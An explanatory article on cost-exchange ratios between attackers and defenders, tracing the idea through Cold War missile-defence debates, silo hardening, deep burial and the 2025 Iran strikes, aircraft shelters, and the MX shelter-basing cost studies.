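# Cost-exchange ratios between attackers and hardened, dispersed or mobile targets

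## What a cost-exchange ratio measures

A cost-exchange ratio compares what an attacker must spend to destroy one more protected asset with what the defender must spend to add one. The asset may be a missile in a silo, an aircraft in a shelter, a city defended by interceptors, a factory or a data centre. American defence analysts developed the comparison in the 1960s, when the United States was deciding whether to build defences against Soviet missiles. It came back into use in the 1980s with President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), and again in the 2020s with cheap drones.

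A cost-exchange ratio is based on the idea that when a defender spends money on protection, the attacker can respond by spending more on weapons. If the defender builds another shelter, for example, the attacker can buy another missile. If each missile destroys one shelter and both sides have the same budget, the side buying the cheaper item can keep this up for longer.

As a fraction, with R for the ratio:

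R = (attacker's extra cost of destroying one more protected asset) ÷ (defender's extra cost of adding one)

The cost-exchange ratio, R, is the attacker's cost of destroying a target divided by the defender's extra cost of adding or protecting it. An R above 1 favours the defender, and an R below 1 favours the attacker. If a protected missile costs the defender $2 million to add and the attacker $6 million to destroy, R is 3. For an asset that would exist anyway, the defender's extra cost is the cost of protecting it. If the defender builds a duplicate, its price counts too.

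Much of the literature uses the inverse of R. Field and Spergel (1986), in *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense*, divide the defence's cost of destroying a missile by the offence's cost of deploying another one. Donohue (1994) does the same in *Star Wars*, an account of a study of SDI that he led at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His ratios run from 1.5 to 5.8, or roughly 0.67 down to 0.17 in terms of R. At 5.8, the worst figure for the defence, the defender pays nearly six dollars to offset each dollar that the attacker adds. Anyone comparing two sources has to check first which side's cost is the numerator.

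### Why the margin matters

Both costs in the ratio are marginal costs, meaning the cost of one more unit. Using average costs instead can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a defender has spent $50 billion on radars and a command network, and pays $10 million for each interceptor. The first thousand interceptors cost an average of $60 million each, but the next one costs $10 million. If one interceptor cancels one warhead, and each extra warhead costs the attacker $20 million, the defender pays three times as much as the attacker on average but half as much at the margin. An attacker considering a hundred more warheads should therefore expect to spend $2 billion on them, while the defender spends $1 billion to cancel them. The $50 billion doesn't affect this comparison because it has already been spent.

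For this reason Donohue excluded missiles the Soviet Union had bought by 1985 from Soviet costs, and counted only new missiles, modifications and fifteen years of upkeep. This made the defence look worse, because the Soviet Union had already paid much of the cost of reaching the margin and the United States had paid almost none. He grants that the average is useful because it shows the cost of reaching the margin, and a good ratio there doesn't help a country that can't afford to reach it.

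Attackers also face marginal costs. Kent (2008), an Air Force general who spent decades on nuclear planning, recalls in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, a colleague who wanted two warheads for every Soviet silo and claimed that each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo. That claim undercut his case for the second warhead. The first destroys 0.9 of a silo on average, while the second adds only 0.09 because it matters only in the 10 per cent of cases where the first fails. Per silo destroyed, the second warhead therefore costs ten times as much as the first.

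### The break-even condition

R is a price. Whether any targets survive also depends on the spending ratio, which is what the attacker spends on attack divided by what the defender spends on protection.

The number of assets a defender can protect is the protection budget divided by the cost of protecting each one. The number an attacker can destroy is the attack budget divided by the cost of destroying each one. Some assets survive only if the first number is larger, which means that R, the cost of destroying an asset divided by the cost of protecting it, must be greater than the attack budget divided by the protection budget.

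Suppose the attacker spends 100 times as much as the defender spends on protection. The defender spends $10 million to protect ten assets at $1 million each, and the attacker has $1 billion. If R is 50, each asset costs $50 million to destroy, and the attacker can destroy all ten with half the money left. If R is 100, destroying all ten takes the whole $1 billion. If R is 200, the attacker can afford to destroy only five. In general, assets survive only when R exceeds the spending ratio, and the surviving share is then 1 − (spending ratio / R).

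An R of 1 is therefore the dividing line only when both sides spend the same amount. The derivation also assumes that each side's cost per asset is constant. If the tenth asset costs more to protect than the first, or less to destroy, total costs determine whether any assets survive, and marginal costs determine which side gains from the next round of spending.

### Weapon counts, price tags and budgets

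The number of weapons needed per target is different from the cost-exchange ratio, though the two are easily confused. In the 1960s three Pentagon analysts described as "ridiculous" a war plan that assigned five warheads to each of some forty suspected missile-defence sites around Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. Kent recalculated the results for an attack with 1,000 warheads, using pessimistic assumptions about the defences. If the planners assigned no warheads to the sites, 520 would get through to other targets. With four on each site, 696 would get through. The planned five per site was close to the best choice, with 694 getting through.

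Neither the five nor the 694 is a cost ratio, because neither includes prices. Suppose each warhead costs $2 million, so destroying a site with five of them costs $10 million. If adding a site costs the defender $5 million, R is 2 and the exchange favors the defender. If adding a site costs $50 million, R is 0.2 and the exchange favors the attacker, although destroying the site still takes five warheads.

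A more common mistake is to compare the weapon's price with the target's value. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), the economist Thomas Schelling reports being asked whether he would buy a hundred-dollar nylon vest to stop a five-cent bullet, as though a cost ratio of 2,000 to 1 made the vest a poor investment. He would buy it if he valued his life. The cost comparison matters to the attacker, who must decide whether to buy a bullet knowing that a vest can stop it. He has wasted his money if vests are cheap, but has done well if they are expensive, because he has made his enemy pay for one.

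Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, made the same kind of comparison in April 2026, after Iran had struck several data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* reported that he asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out, a ratio of four million to one. The remark has some force as a point about insurance, since many people can find $5,000 and an insurer has to worry about all of them. As an estimate of R, however, both the numerator and the denominator are wrong.

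The attacker's side of the ratio should be the cost of destroying the facility, but $5,000 is the cost of launching one drone. Some drones miss, defences stop others, and each one that arrives damages only part of a large site, which the owner then repairs. If, for illustration, one drone in ten arrives and each hit does $20 million of lasting damage, destroying the whole facility takes 1,000 hits and 10,000 drones, at a cost of $50 million. That is still a bargain for the attacker, but it is ten thousand times the figure in the remark. The attacker also faces retaliation. The extra punishment may have been slight for Iran, which American and Israeli forces were already bombing, but for a government at peace it could easily outweigh the price of the drones.

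The defender's $20 billion is the value of the facility, and it belongs in the cost-exchange ratio, R, only if the defender's next step is to build a second one. If the owner can instead protect the existing facility for $100 million, and this raises the attacker's cost from $50 million to $250 million, R for that purchase is 2.5, regardless of what the facility cost to build. The facility's value still affects the spending ratio because it determines how much each side is willing to spend. For example, an attacker may readily accept a cost of $250 million to do $20 billion of damage.

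R doesn't determine whether a side can afford the contest. A defender with an R of 10 loses everything to an attacker who spends twenty times as much. A defender with an R of 0.2 pays five dollars to offset each dollar of attack, but still keeps something as long as the attacker spends less than a fifth as much. Rich countries can afford bad ratios against poor opponents, and a good ratio may not save a small country from a large one.

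### Missile defence and the Nitze criterion

The idea became policy through a study that Kent ran at the Pentagon in 1964. He asked how the United States could best limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, and compared fallout shelters, missile defence, bomber defence, anti-submarine warfare and strikes on Soviet missiles before launch. He estimated that it would cost $28 billion to keep 70 per cent of Americans alive in the attack he assumed. His team let the Soviet side adapt to whatever the United States built, because assuming a passive enemy would have made the defences look more effective than they were.

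The published report put the ratio of American to Soviet costs at 0.8 for 70 per cent survival and 1.7 for 90 per cent, so the defence cost less than the attack at the lower level. But the team had converted roubles at the official exchange rate, which overstated what the Soviet Union paid for its missiles. Pricing Soviet missiles like American ones raised the ratios to about 2 to 1 for 70 per cent survival (an R of 0.5) and probably 6 to 1 for 90 per cent (an R of about 0.17), so the defence cost more at both levels.

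After seeing the corrected figures, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should instead negotiate limits on defences with the Soviet Union. Donohue likewise considers the ratio a major reason the United States accepted the tight restrictions of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By then, missiles that carried several warheads had made the ratio even worse for the defence.

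Reagan reopened the matter in 1983. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, his arms-control adviser Paul Nitze, a veteran of the treaty negotiations, set conditions for deploying whatever SDI produced. The State Department's *Editorial Note* places the speech just before a new round of arms talks with the Soviet Union. The defences had to work, survive attack and be "cost effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding defence had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add offence, or, in the terms used here, that R had to be above 1.

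Some of Reagan's officials suspected that Nitze meant to trade SDI away for an arms agreement, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The chapter accepts that he wanted a deal but argues that he was seeking a managed shift from offence to defence. SDI's supporters used the test to defend the programme. In the mid-1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* claimed that the ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose it. Donohue's figures did not support this claim. Even with mostly generous assumptions, including sensors that never mistook a decoy for a warhead, his team got R above 1 only by assuming an interceptor far lighter than any that manufacturers were then willing to design.

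*A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) is the fullest critique of the cost-exchange test itself. Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official, argues that the test rests on unstated assumptions that the adversary knows the true ratio, wants to spend more on beating the defence, has the money, and doesn't already believe it can get through. He also objects that critics apply the test only to missile defence. A Ford-class aircraft carrier cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it surely costs far less, yet the United States keeps buying carriers. His main objection is that the test ignores what the defence is for. If interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, no sensible person would object that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads. A defence may also deter an attack, a benefit no one can price.

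Nitze was asking what the Soviet Union would do next, not whether a city is worth more than an interceptor. Against a rival able and willing to respond, an R below 1 means that the rival can cancel each addition to the defence for less than it cost, leaving the cities as exposed as before. The value of the cities makes the defender willing to keep paying, but it doesn't make the attacker's response more expensive. The carrier is a poor comparison because setting its $13 billion price against that of a missile compares a target's value with a weapon's price and leaves out the misses, the escorts and the retaliation. Navies also buy carriers for purposes other than countering missiles, which is nearly all an interceptor does.

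Costlow is right when the rival cannot respond, and the break-even condition explains why. North Korea spends so much less than the United States that a defence with a poor R could still save most of what it protects. Requiring R to be above 1 makes sense when the two sides have similar budgets, as they roughly did in the case Nitze considered, but it is too strict to apply to every defence against every opponent. The reply also doesn't resolve Costlow's doubt about what the adversary knows, since a government acts on the ratio it believes in, which may be some way from the true one.

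### Whether the enemy's costs should count

Analysts who use cost-exchange ratios assume that a cost to the enemy is a gain to their own side. Schelling questioned this assumption in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on defence economics. The economist Frederic Scherer had said he couldn't see why a nation should weigh its own costs against its enemy's. Schelling set out to defend the practice and found the logic harder than he had expected.

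Treating an enemy's cost as one's own gain is sound in a zero-sum contest, where whatever one side loses the other gains. Fuel or money the enemy spends in one place is unavailable on another front, so his cost is a convenient measure of one's own gain there. Even then, both sides' costs have to be converted to a common measure of military worth, and Schelling warned against using foreign exchange rates to do this, as Kent's team had mistakenly done. But war is almost never zero-sum. Both sides want to avoid accidents, and neither necessarily gains when the other's civilians go cold.

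In Schelling's example, an enemy plans to buy 100 moderately hardened missiles at $1 each, expecting 50 to survive an attack. We then invent a device that would leave only 25. He can buy invulnerable missiles at $2.20 each, so he buys 50 of those for $110 instead. The device has cost him $10. He still has 50 missiles to retaliate with, but only 50 to strike first with instead of 100. If we fear a first strike, we have gained far more than $10. But if he could also buy flimsy missiles at 53 cents each, a quarter of which would survive, he would buy 200 of those for $106. The device would then have cost him $6 and left him with twice as many missiles to strike first with as he originally planned. A price difference of a few cents, which hardly matters to him, can therefore change the device from a success into a serious mistake for us.

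This doesn't affect the break-even condition, which concerns how many assets survive, not anyone's welfare. It does weaken the inference from "R is above 1" to "the defender is better off". Conversely, Donohue suggests that the United States might sensibly have accepted a losing ratio against Soviet missiles if its defences had pushed the Soviet Union to rely more on long-range bombers.

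## Hardening: what strengthening or burying a target buys

Hardening a target makes each arriving weapon less likely to destroy it, so the attacker has to send more or better weapons. This raises the attacker's cost, which is the numerator of the cost-exchange ratio, R. How much R rises depends on how close the weapons land. Cold War analysts worked out this relation for missile silos, the underground concrete tubes that house intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and much of it also applies to bunkers and aircraft shelters.

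### The kill-probability formula

Hardness is the stress a structure withstands before it fails. For silos, analysts usually give it as blast pressure above normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which a given weapon destroys a target of given hardness, and the circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance that one arriving weapon destroys its target is

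single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius (LR) equals the circular error probable (CEP), half the weapons land close enough to destroy the target, so the kill probability is 50 per cent. When LR is twice CEP, the target's chance of survival is (1/2)^4, or one in sixteen, and the kill probability is 94 per cent.

*Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) derives the lethal radius from a standard approximation for the blast of a nuclear explosion at ground level. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the weapon's explosive yield. For very hard targets, it is also roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the target's hardness, because pressure close to the explosion falls with the cube of the distance, so halving the distance raises the pressure about eightfold.

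Suppose an attacker's lethal radius (LR) is twice its circular error probable (CEP), and the defender makes the target eight times harder. LR halves, and the kill probability drops from 94 to 50 per cent. The attacker can restore it with four shots, since the target then survives only if all four fail, which happens one time in sixteen. A single shot with half the CEP or eight times the yield would also restore it.

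These exponents favor the attacker. The defender must increase hardness eightfold to offset each halving of the CEP, and a thousandfold to offset a tenfold improvement in accuracy.

### From hardness to a cost ratio

Whether hardening favours the defender depends on what the weapons and the hardening cost. Suppose each weapon costs $2 million and the defender pays $4 million to make a shelter eight times harder. The attacker now needs four weapons, costing $8 million, for a 94 per cent chance of destroying it, so R is 2. If the hardening had cost $16 million, R would be 0.5. But if the attacker can halve the CEP by adding $1 million of better guidance to each weapon, one $3 million weapon gives the same 94 per cent chance, and R for the $4 million hardening falls to 0.75.

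The attacker also designs the new guidance only once, and every weapon that carries it is then more effective against every shelter. The defender has to pour concrete at each shelter separately.

The attacker's cost per shelter also depends on what share of the shelters it must destroy. An attacker that needs to destroy only half can send one weapon to each and pay $4 million per shelter destroyed, for an R of 1. Going from three weapons per shelter to four raises the kill probability by only about 6 percentage points, so each additional shelter destroyed that way costs $32 million. Hardening therefore works best against an attacker that can't tolerate survivors, such as a government hoping to disarm a nuclear rival.

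### What the formula leaves out

The formula's best-known application was to the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles, whose silos analysts usually rated at 2,000 psi. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, begin with the standard calculation. A warhead from the most accurate version of the Soviet SS-19 missile had a yield of about 550 kilotons, a lethal radius of roughly 300 metres against such a silo, and an estimated CEP of 250 metres. One warhead would destroy the silo 63 per cent of the time and two would do so 86 per cent of the time, so on paper 2,000 warheads could eliminate nearly 90 per cent of the force.

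That assumes every missile works. A weapon that works 75 per cent of the time has at most a 75 per cent chance of destroying its target, however accurate it is. At that reliability, which Bunn and Tsipis thought plausible for Soviet missiles, the two-warhead figure falls to 72 per cent. They then calculated the effects of other setbacks for the attacker, separately and together.

| Change from the attacker's plan | Silos destroyed by two warheads each |
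|---|---|
| None (75 per cent reliability) | 72% |
| CEP 10 per cent larger | 66% |
| Reliability 10 per cent lower | 67% |
| Effective yield 25 per cent lower | 66% |
| Silos 20 per cent harder | 68% |
| Interference from earlier explosions | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

Planners call this interference fratricide. A nuclear explosion near the ground sends up thousands of tons of dust and debris, and a warhead arriving at six kilometres per second can break up if it hits a particle weighing a few grams. If the attacker waits for the debris to settle, the defender has time to launch the missiles that survived the first wave. If a quarter of the missiles escape in the interval, the attack destroys only 56 per cent of them, even if nothing else goes wrong.

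Fratricide also undermines the rule that four shots make up for a halved lethal radius, because it makes later shots less effective than the first. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that a third wave would raise the share of targets destroyed from 45 to 57 per cent, using 1,000 Soviet warheads to destroy about 250 American ones.

Some errors don't average out over a large attack. If a map or a model of the earth's gravity is slightly wrong, every warhead aimed at the same missile field may miss in the same direction. Bunn and Tsipis found that an offset under about 100 metres hardly mattered against 2,000-psi silos, but an attacker couldn't rule out a larger one. No one had exposed a silo to a real nuclear explosion either, so estimates of silo hardness came from calculations and scale models.

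A target's hardness also depends on the weapon's yield. According to Snyder, a silo able to survive 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton explosion might fail at the same pressure from a one-megaton explosion, because the larger explosion sustains the pressure for longer. The lethal radius is also inexact, since some targets inside it survive and some outside it fail. Snyder still considers the simple formula a good approximation if the analyst adjusts the hardness for the yield.

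These uncertainties gave a Soviet planner good reason to hesitate, but they were a less comfortable basis for American policy. *The MX Basing Debate* (Medalia, 1981), a review of the options for Congress, reports the counterargument that the Soviet calculation was the one that mattered, and that it might be made in a desperate crisis when a limited attack looked like the least bad choice. An attacker's doubts can protect a silo at no cost to the defender, but the defender can't verify them or make sure they last.

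### How accuracy overtook the silo

The Minuteman debate became urgent because Soviet guidance had improved. An early SS-19 had a CEP of about 390 metres and a 38 per cent chance of destroying a 2,000-psi silo, according to data in Medalia's *MX Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Program* (1977, updated until the end of 1981). The later version that Bunn and Tsipis analysed had about the same yield but a 63 per cent chance. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that by September 1981 Congress and the Pentagon had agreed to look for something more survivable than a hardened silo for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile.

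On 2 October 1981 President Reagan rejected his predecessor's plan to shuttle MX missiles among thousands of shelters. He proposed placing them at first in "superhard" silos, rebuilt to withstand 5,000 psi. His administration conceded that this would do little to make the missiles less vulnerable, but argued that it would add to Soviet uncertainty and get the MX into service by 1986 while engineers worked on something better.

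Under the blast approximation, raising hardness from 2,000 to 5,000 psi shrinks the SS-19's lethal radius from about 300 to 220 metres and cuts its kill probability from 63 to about 42 per cent. To get back to 63 per cent, the Soviet Union needed either 1.8 times as many warheads or a CEP of 185 metres instead of 250.

The Air Force's estimates allow a rough cost ratio. Modifying 40 Minuteman silos for the MX, with supporting facilities, would cost $5.6 billion, or $140 million per silo, but hardening accounted for less than a fifth of the planned spending on silo basing. If that share applied to these 40 silos, hardening would cost at most $28 million each. Developing and buying the MX cost about $6 million per warhead. An attacker who had planned on two warheads per silo would now need 3.7. If Soviet warheads cost the same as the MX's, these would cost about $22 million, which puts R at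 0.8 or somewhat higher. However, the attacker would have spent more than half of that $22 million to attack an unimproved silo. If the Soviet Union improved its guidance instead, hardening would not increase the number of warheads it needed.

Critics such as Harold Brown, Defense Secretary until January 1981, made the same point. Brown predicted that by the late 1980s a warhead could land in the middle of a silo cover, and said that hardening couldn't save a silo inside the crater. Critics also objected that putting ten warheads in one silo made it an unusually attractive target. Bunn and Tsipis, who doubted the wider alarm, agreed on this point. They calculated that 200 Soviet warheads, half of them very large, could destroy 77 of 100 silo-based MX missiles and the 770 warheads they carried, even after allowing for fratricide and bad luck. In December 1981 the Senate voted 90 to 4 to limit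 spending on superhardening.

Silo hardening turned out better than the critics expected. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin 2019), a history of the basing programme, describes tests in which heavily reinforced concrete proved surprisingly ductile and dry soil absorbed ground shock much faster than engineers had assumed. New research on craters from Pacific nuclear tests also supported calculations that craters on land would be far smaller than the official manuals predicted, so a silo could survive a closer miss. Researchers came to believe they could make silos 50 to 100 times harder than Minuteman's.

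Supporters of superhardening argued that it would force the Soviet Union to adopt expensive new technology and an awkward mix of missiles, and leave it unsure of the result. Opponents replied that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to overcome any hardness the engineers achieved. The opponents won, and the Air Force put 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, beginning in 1986. It had retired them all by 2005.

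Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better guidance has since made hardening a poor way to protect nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief on their results, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. According to the formula, with yield unchanged, that rise requires a CEP about five times smaller. A silo would have to become about 120 times harder to offset the rise, which is more than the superhard programme aimed for.

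Better accuracy also removes much of the protection that fratricide once gave. A warhead that explodes too far away leaves the silo standing and fills the air above it with debris that can destroy the next warhead. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) explains the argument that a modern warhead either fails in flight or destroys its target, so a spare is needed only where the earlier one never exploded and left no debris. Reliability still limits the chance that a single warhead will destroy the silo, but the attacker can again raise that chance by sending more.

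Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted the technical point in a letter to Physics and Society (2018) but doubted its importance. They wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their nuclear weapons in silos, and that both also had submarines, bombers or mobile launchers. Lieber and Press answered that many nuclear-armed states keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and command their forces from hardened bunkers. Their reply is stronger on the value of hardening itself. Carr and MacDonald's examples show that governments have other ways to protect weapons, most of which rely on the attacker not knowing where the weapon is.

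Snyder extends the argument to conventional explosives. He calculates that two American cruise missiles, the Tomahawk and the JASSM, would typically have well over a 90 per cent chance of destroying a missile in its silo, about as good as nuclear ballistic missiles. Public sources put the cruise missiles' CEP below three metres. This result is less certain than the nuclear one, because the shock-absorbing mounts inside silos are secret and Snyder had to infer their limits by comparing ground motion from nuclear and conventional explosions. It also covers only missiles that reach the silo. If it is right, a government could attack a silo with weapons costing a few million dollars each and would not have to be the first to use a nuclear weapon, which was by far the greatest drawback of attacking with nuclear missiles.

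### Deep burial and the strikes on Iran

Burying a target deeper offsets improvements in missile accuracy for a while, because under enough rock the target may survive even a direct hit. Reagan's planners considered silos several thousand feet deep and caverns inside mountains, and Medalia judged that either would probably protect the missiles. But getting the missiles out after an attack would be difficult. In the mountain version, machines stored inside would dig tunnels to the surface, and a Pentagon study could not establish whether that would take hours or months. OTA expected a delay of several days between the order and the launch.

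An attacker can therefore defeat a deeply buried site by closing its entrances instead of destroying it. The owner has to replace a destroyed site but can reopen a closed one by digging through, so the attacker may have to pay for another strike. The value of closing a site depends on what is inside. A missile needed within the hour is useless behind a blocked tunnel. A factory or data centre has to stop work if it loses power, staff or supplies, but stored material can stay there until the entrances are reopened.

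On 22 June 2025 the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites. Seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, the largest conventional penetrating weapons in the American arsenal, on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. A submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Fordow lies under roughly 80 to 90 metres of mountain rock, by most public estimates. President Trump declared the enrichment facilities "completely and totally obliterated".

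Within days, news organisations obtained a preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. It reportedly found that the strikes had closed the entrances to two of the sites without collapsing the underground halls, and had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe disagreed, saying new intelligence showed that several key facilities had been destroyed and would take Iran years to rebuild. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency, described severe damage but thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

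These estimates partly measure different things. Destroying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, can set back Iran's industrial capacity by years without destroying the uranium it has already enriched. The agency estimated in September 2025 that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. Its inspectors had not been able to verify the stock since.

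R depends on how much damage the bombs did, which is disputed. Suppose, for illustration, that each bomb cost $10 million, so the fourteen cost $140 million. A four-month delay would then have cost the attacker $35 million a month, and a two-year delay about $6 million a month. Neither figure includes the bombers, which the United States already owned and which had cost about $2 billion each, including development. A country without such bombers would have to buy them first, so the same mountain offers much better protection against most attackers than it did against the United States.

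### Aircraft shelters in the Western Pacific

Aircraft shelters are a more modest example of hardening, and a more typical one for most defenders. In *Concrete Sky* (2025), a Hudson Institute report, Timothy Walton and Thomas Shugart counted more than 800 hardened aircraft shelters at Chinese air bases, over twice as many as in the early 2010s. By their count, the United States added two over the same period at bases within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, excluding bases in South Korea. They want the United States to build many more.

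General Kenneth Wilsbach, then commander of American air forces in the Pacific, said in 2023 that he was not a big fan of hardening. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, when American bombs went through the roofs of Iraqi shelters. The coalition damaged or destroyed 375 of Iraq's 594 shelters, according to the Air Force's survey of the war.

Wilsbach's argument repeats the one about silos, and it is right that a shelter won't stop an accurate bomb designed to pierce it. But sheltering aircraft rules out a cheap form of attack that had no equivalent for silos. A single missile that scatters small bomblets can wreck several aircraft standing in the open. If such a missile costs $5 million and destroys six fighters, the attacker pays about $0.8 million for each. If each fighter is in a $10 million shelter, the attacker needs at least one accurate missile per shelter. At the same missile price, R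 is 0.5 if one is enough and 1 if unreliability means sending two. Neither ratio favors the defender. Still, the attacker's cost per fighter, each worth perhaps $90 million, has risen six- to twelvefold. If the attacker has a limited stock of accurate missiles and can't replace them during the war, the number of missiles the shelters use up may matter more than their price.

A sheltered aircraft still depends on its runway, as a buried missile depends on its tunnel. Kelly Grieco and colleagues at the Stimson Center, another Washington research institute, estimated in December 2024 that Chinese missiles could keep American fighters from using runways in Japan for about the first twelve days of a war. The estimate depends on how many missiles China fires at runways and how quickly crews fill the craters. If it is roughly right, building more shelters without adding repair crews would save aircraft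 for later in the war, but they couldn't take off when the United States most needed them.

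## Dispersal and decoys: many aim points for few assets

Even if an attacker's weapons can destroy any shelter, the defender can build more shelters than the attacker has weapons. Each place the attacker must hit separately is an aim point, whether or not anything valuable is there. A defender can add aim points by splitting its assets among more sites, or by building empty sites that look like occupied ones.

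### Splitting assets and adding empty sites

Suppose an army keeps $100 million of spare parts in one warehouse, and the enemy has five missiles, each of which destroys any warehouse it hits. If the army divides the parts equally among ten warehouses, the five missiles destroy $50 million of them. If it leaves the parts where they are and builds nine identical empty warehouses, the average loss is also $50 million, but the enemy has an equal chance of destroying all of the parts or none of them.

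Splitting assets among several buildings prevents a single hit from destroying everything, even if the enemy knows what is in each building. But each site needs its own staff and equipment, a particular problem for factories, and some assets can't be split. An empty decoy building is usually cheaper because it only has to look occupied, but it offers no protection once the enemy can tell it is empty. Hiding many assets instead of one reduces the risk of losing everything to a lucky shot, because good and bad luck average out.

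### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

In 1979 President Carter chose to protect the ten-warhead MX missile mainly with empty sites. As OTA described the plan, the Air Force would build 200 clusters of shelters in the desert valleys of Nevada and Utah. Each cluster would have 23 concrete shelters about a mile apart, one missile, 22 decoys and a large truck. The truck would shuffle the missile and decoys among the shelters so that Soviet observers couldn't tell which shelter held the missile.

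To be sure of hitting the missile, the Soviet Union would have to aim at all 23 shelters. OTA assumed that 85 per cent of Soviet warheads would reach and destroy their targets, so the attacker would need 23 ÷ 0.85, or about 27 warheads, for each missile destroyed. An attack with 2,000 warheads would destroy 1,700 shelters and an average of 74 missiles, leaving about 126 of the 200 missiles intact.

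As long as the attacker has no more warheads than there are shelters, the general formula is

surviving missiles = missiles × (1 − effectiveness × warheads / shelters)

If the attacker sends one warhead to every shelter, 15 per cent of the missiles survive, or 30 of the 200. Most of a second 4,600 warheads would hit shelters that are already destroyed. They would destroy only about 25 more missiles, at roughly 180 warheads per missile, compared with 27 in the first attack.

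OTA estimated that by 1990 the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads available to attack the shelters. By the same arithmetic, about 17 missiles would survive such an attack. If the United States wanted 100 missiles to survive, 4,600 shelters would be enough only against an attack of up to 2,700 warheads. It would need 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters against 7,000 warheads, and 550 missiles in 12,500 shelters against the 12,000 warheads that OTA thought possible by 1995.

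Published cost estimates for Carter's plan differ mostly because they include different expenses. The Air Force put the cost of developing and building it at $33.8 billion in 1980 dollars, and OTA put it at $37.2 billion. Including ten years of operation raised OTA's estimate to $43.5 billion.

### The price of a surviving warhead

Soule and Davison had already studied a similar system for the Congressional Budget Office in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (1979). They used an Air Force cost model, with their own assumptions about Soviet forces, to look for the cheapest mix of shelters and missiles that would leave 100 MX missiles, carrying 1,000 warheads, after an attack.

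In the base case, the Soviet Union has 5,928 warheads on its multiple-warhead missiles and doesn't add more in response to the new shelters. It uses 1,488 against the remaining American silos, leaving 4,440 for the shelters. At 85 per cent reliability, 3,774 of these arrive, and 98 per cent of those destroy their targets, so about 3,700 shelters are lost. The cheapest system that meets the goal has 5,500 shelters and 310 missiles, and about a third of each survive.

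This system would cost $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars, including 12.5 years of operation, or nearly $35 million per surviving warhead. A system that preserved 500 warheads would cost $30.9 billion, and one that preserved 2,000 would cost $40.7 billion. The first 500 survivors would therefore cost about $62 million each, but the next 500 would add less than $8 million each. Most of the money would go toward making the shelters outnumber Soviet warheads. The first 2,500 shelters would preserve only about 150 warheads, and Soule and Davison warned Congress that it couldn't save money by building part of the system.

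They then changed the size of the Soviet arsenal and kept the goal of 1,000 surviving warheads.

| Soviet warheads | Shelters | MX missiles | Total cost (billions) | Extra cost per extra Soviet warhead (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,900 | 3,200 | 250 | $26.6 | – |
| 5,928 (base case) | 5,500 | 310 | $34.7 | – |
| 8,200 | 7,700 | 360 | $41.2 | $2.9 |
| 9,100 | 8,900 | 380 | $44.6 | $3.1 |
| 15,000, smaller | 13,800 | 420 | $47.8 | $1.4 |
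| 23,000, smaller | 21,000 | 520 | $62.5 | $1.6 |

Because the goal is always 1,000 surviving warheads, the total cost in billions is also the average cost per surviving warhead in millions. That cost more than doubles from the smallest Soviet arsenal to the largest. Smaller Soviet warheads are cheaper to offset because the United States can build the shelters 4,000 feet apart instead of 7,000, which saves land and roads and lowers the price of a shelter from $2.6 million to $1.8 million.

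The smallest arsenal in the table assumed deep negotiated cuts. The base case assumed that both sides would keep to SALT II, an arms treaty that Carter signed in 1979 but the Senate never ratified. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, warned in *The MX Weapon System* (1981) that without limits the Soviet Union could build enough warheads to neutralise the MX. Nobody could therefore predict how many shelters the United States would build, or what they would cost. The Air Force's nuclear command thought 4,600 shelters might be too few even under the treaty.

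The designers had left room in each cluster for 11 or 12 more shelters, enough for 6,900 in all. But the added shelters would reduce the minimum spacing to 5,000 feet and help only if the Soviet Union switched to smaller warheads. If it added large warheads instead, the Air Force would need more land.

### The price of a shelter and the price of a warhead

The Pentagon expected to win such a race. It told Congress that a shelter would cost the United States no more than a warhead would cost the Soviet Union. Soule and Davison's figures support this for new missiles. They estimated that each large warhead added to the Soviet force would cost up to $8 million, including its share of the missile, and that offsetting it would cost the United States about $3 million, which puts R as high as about 2.7.

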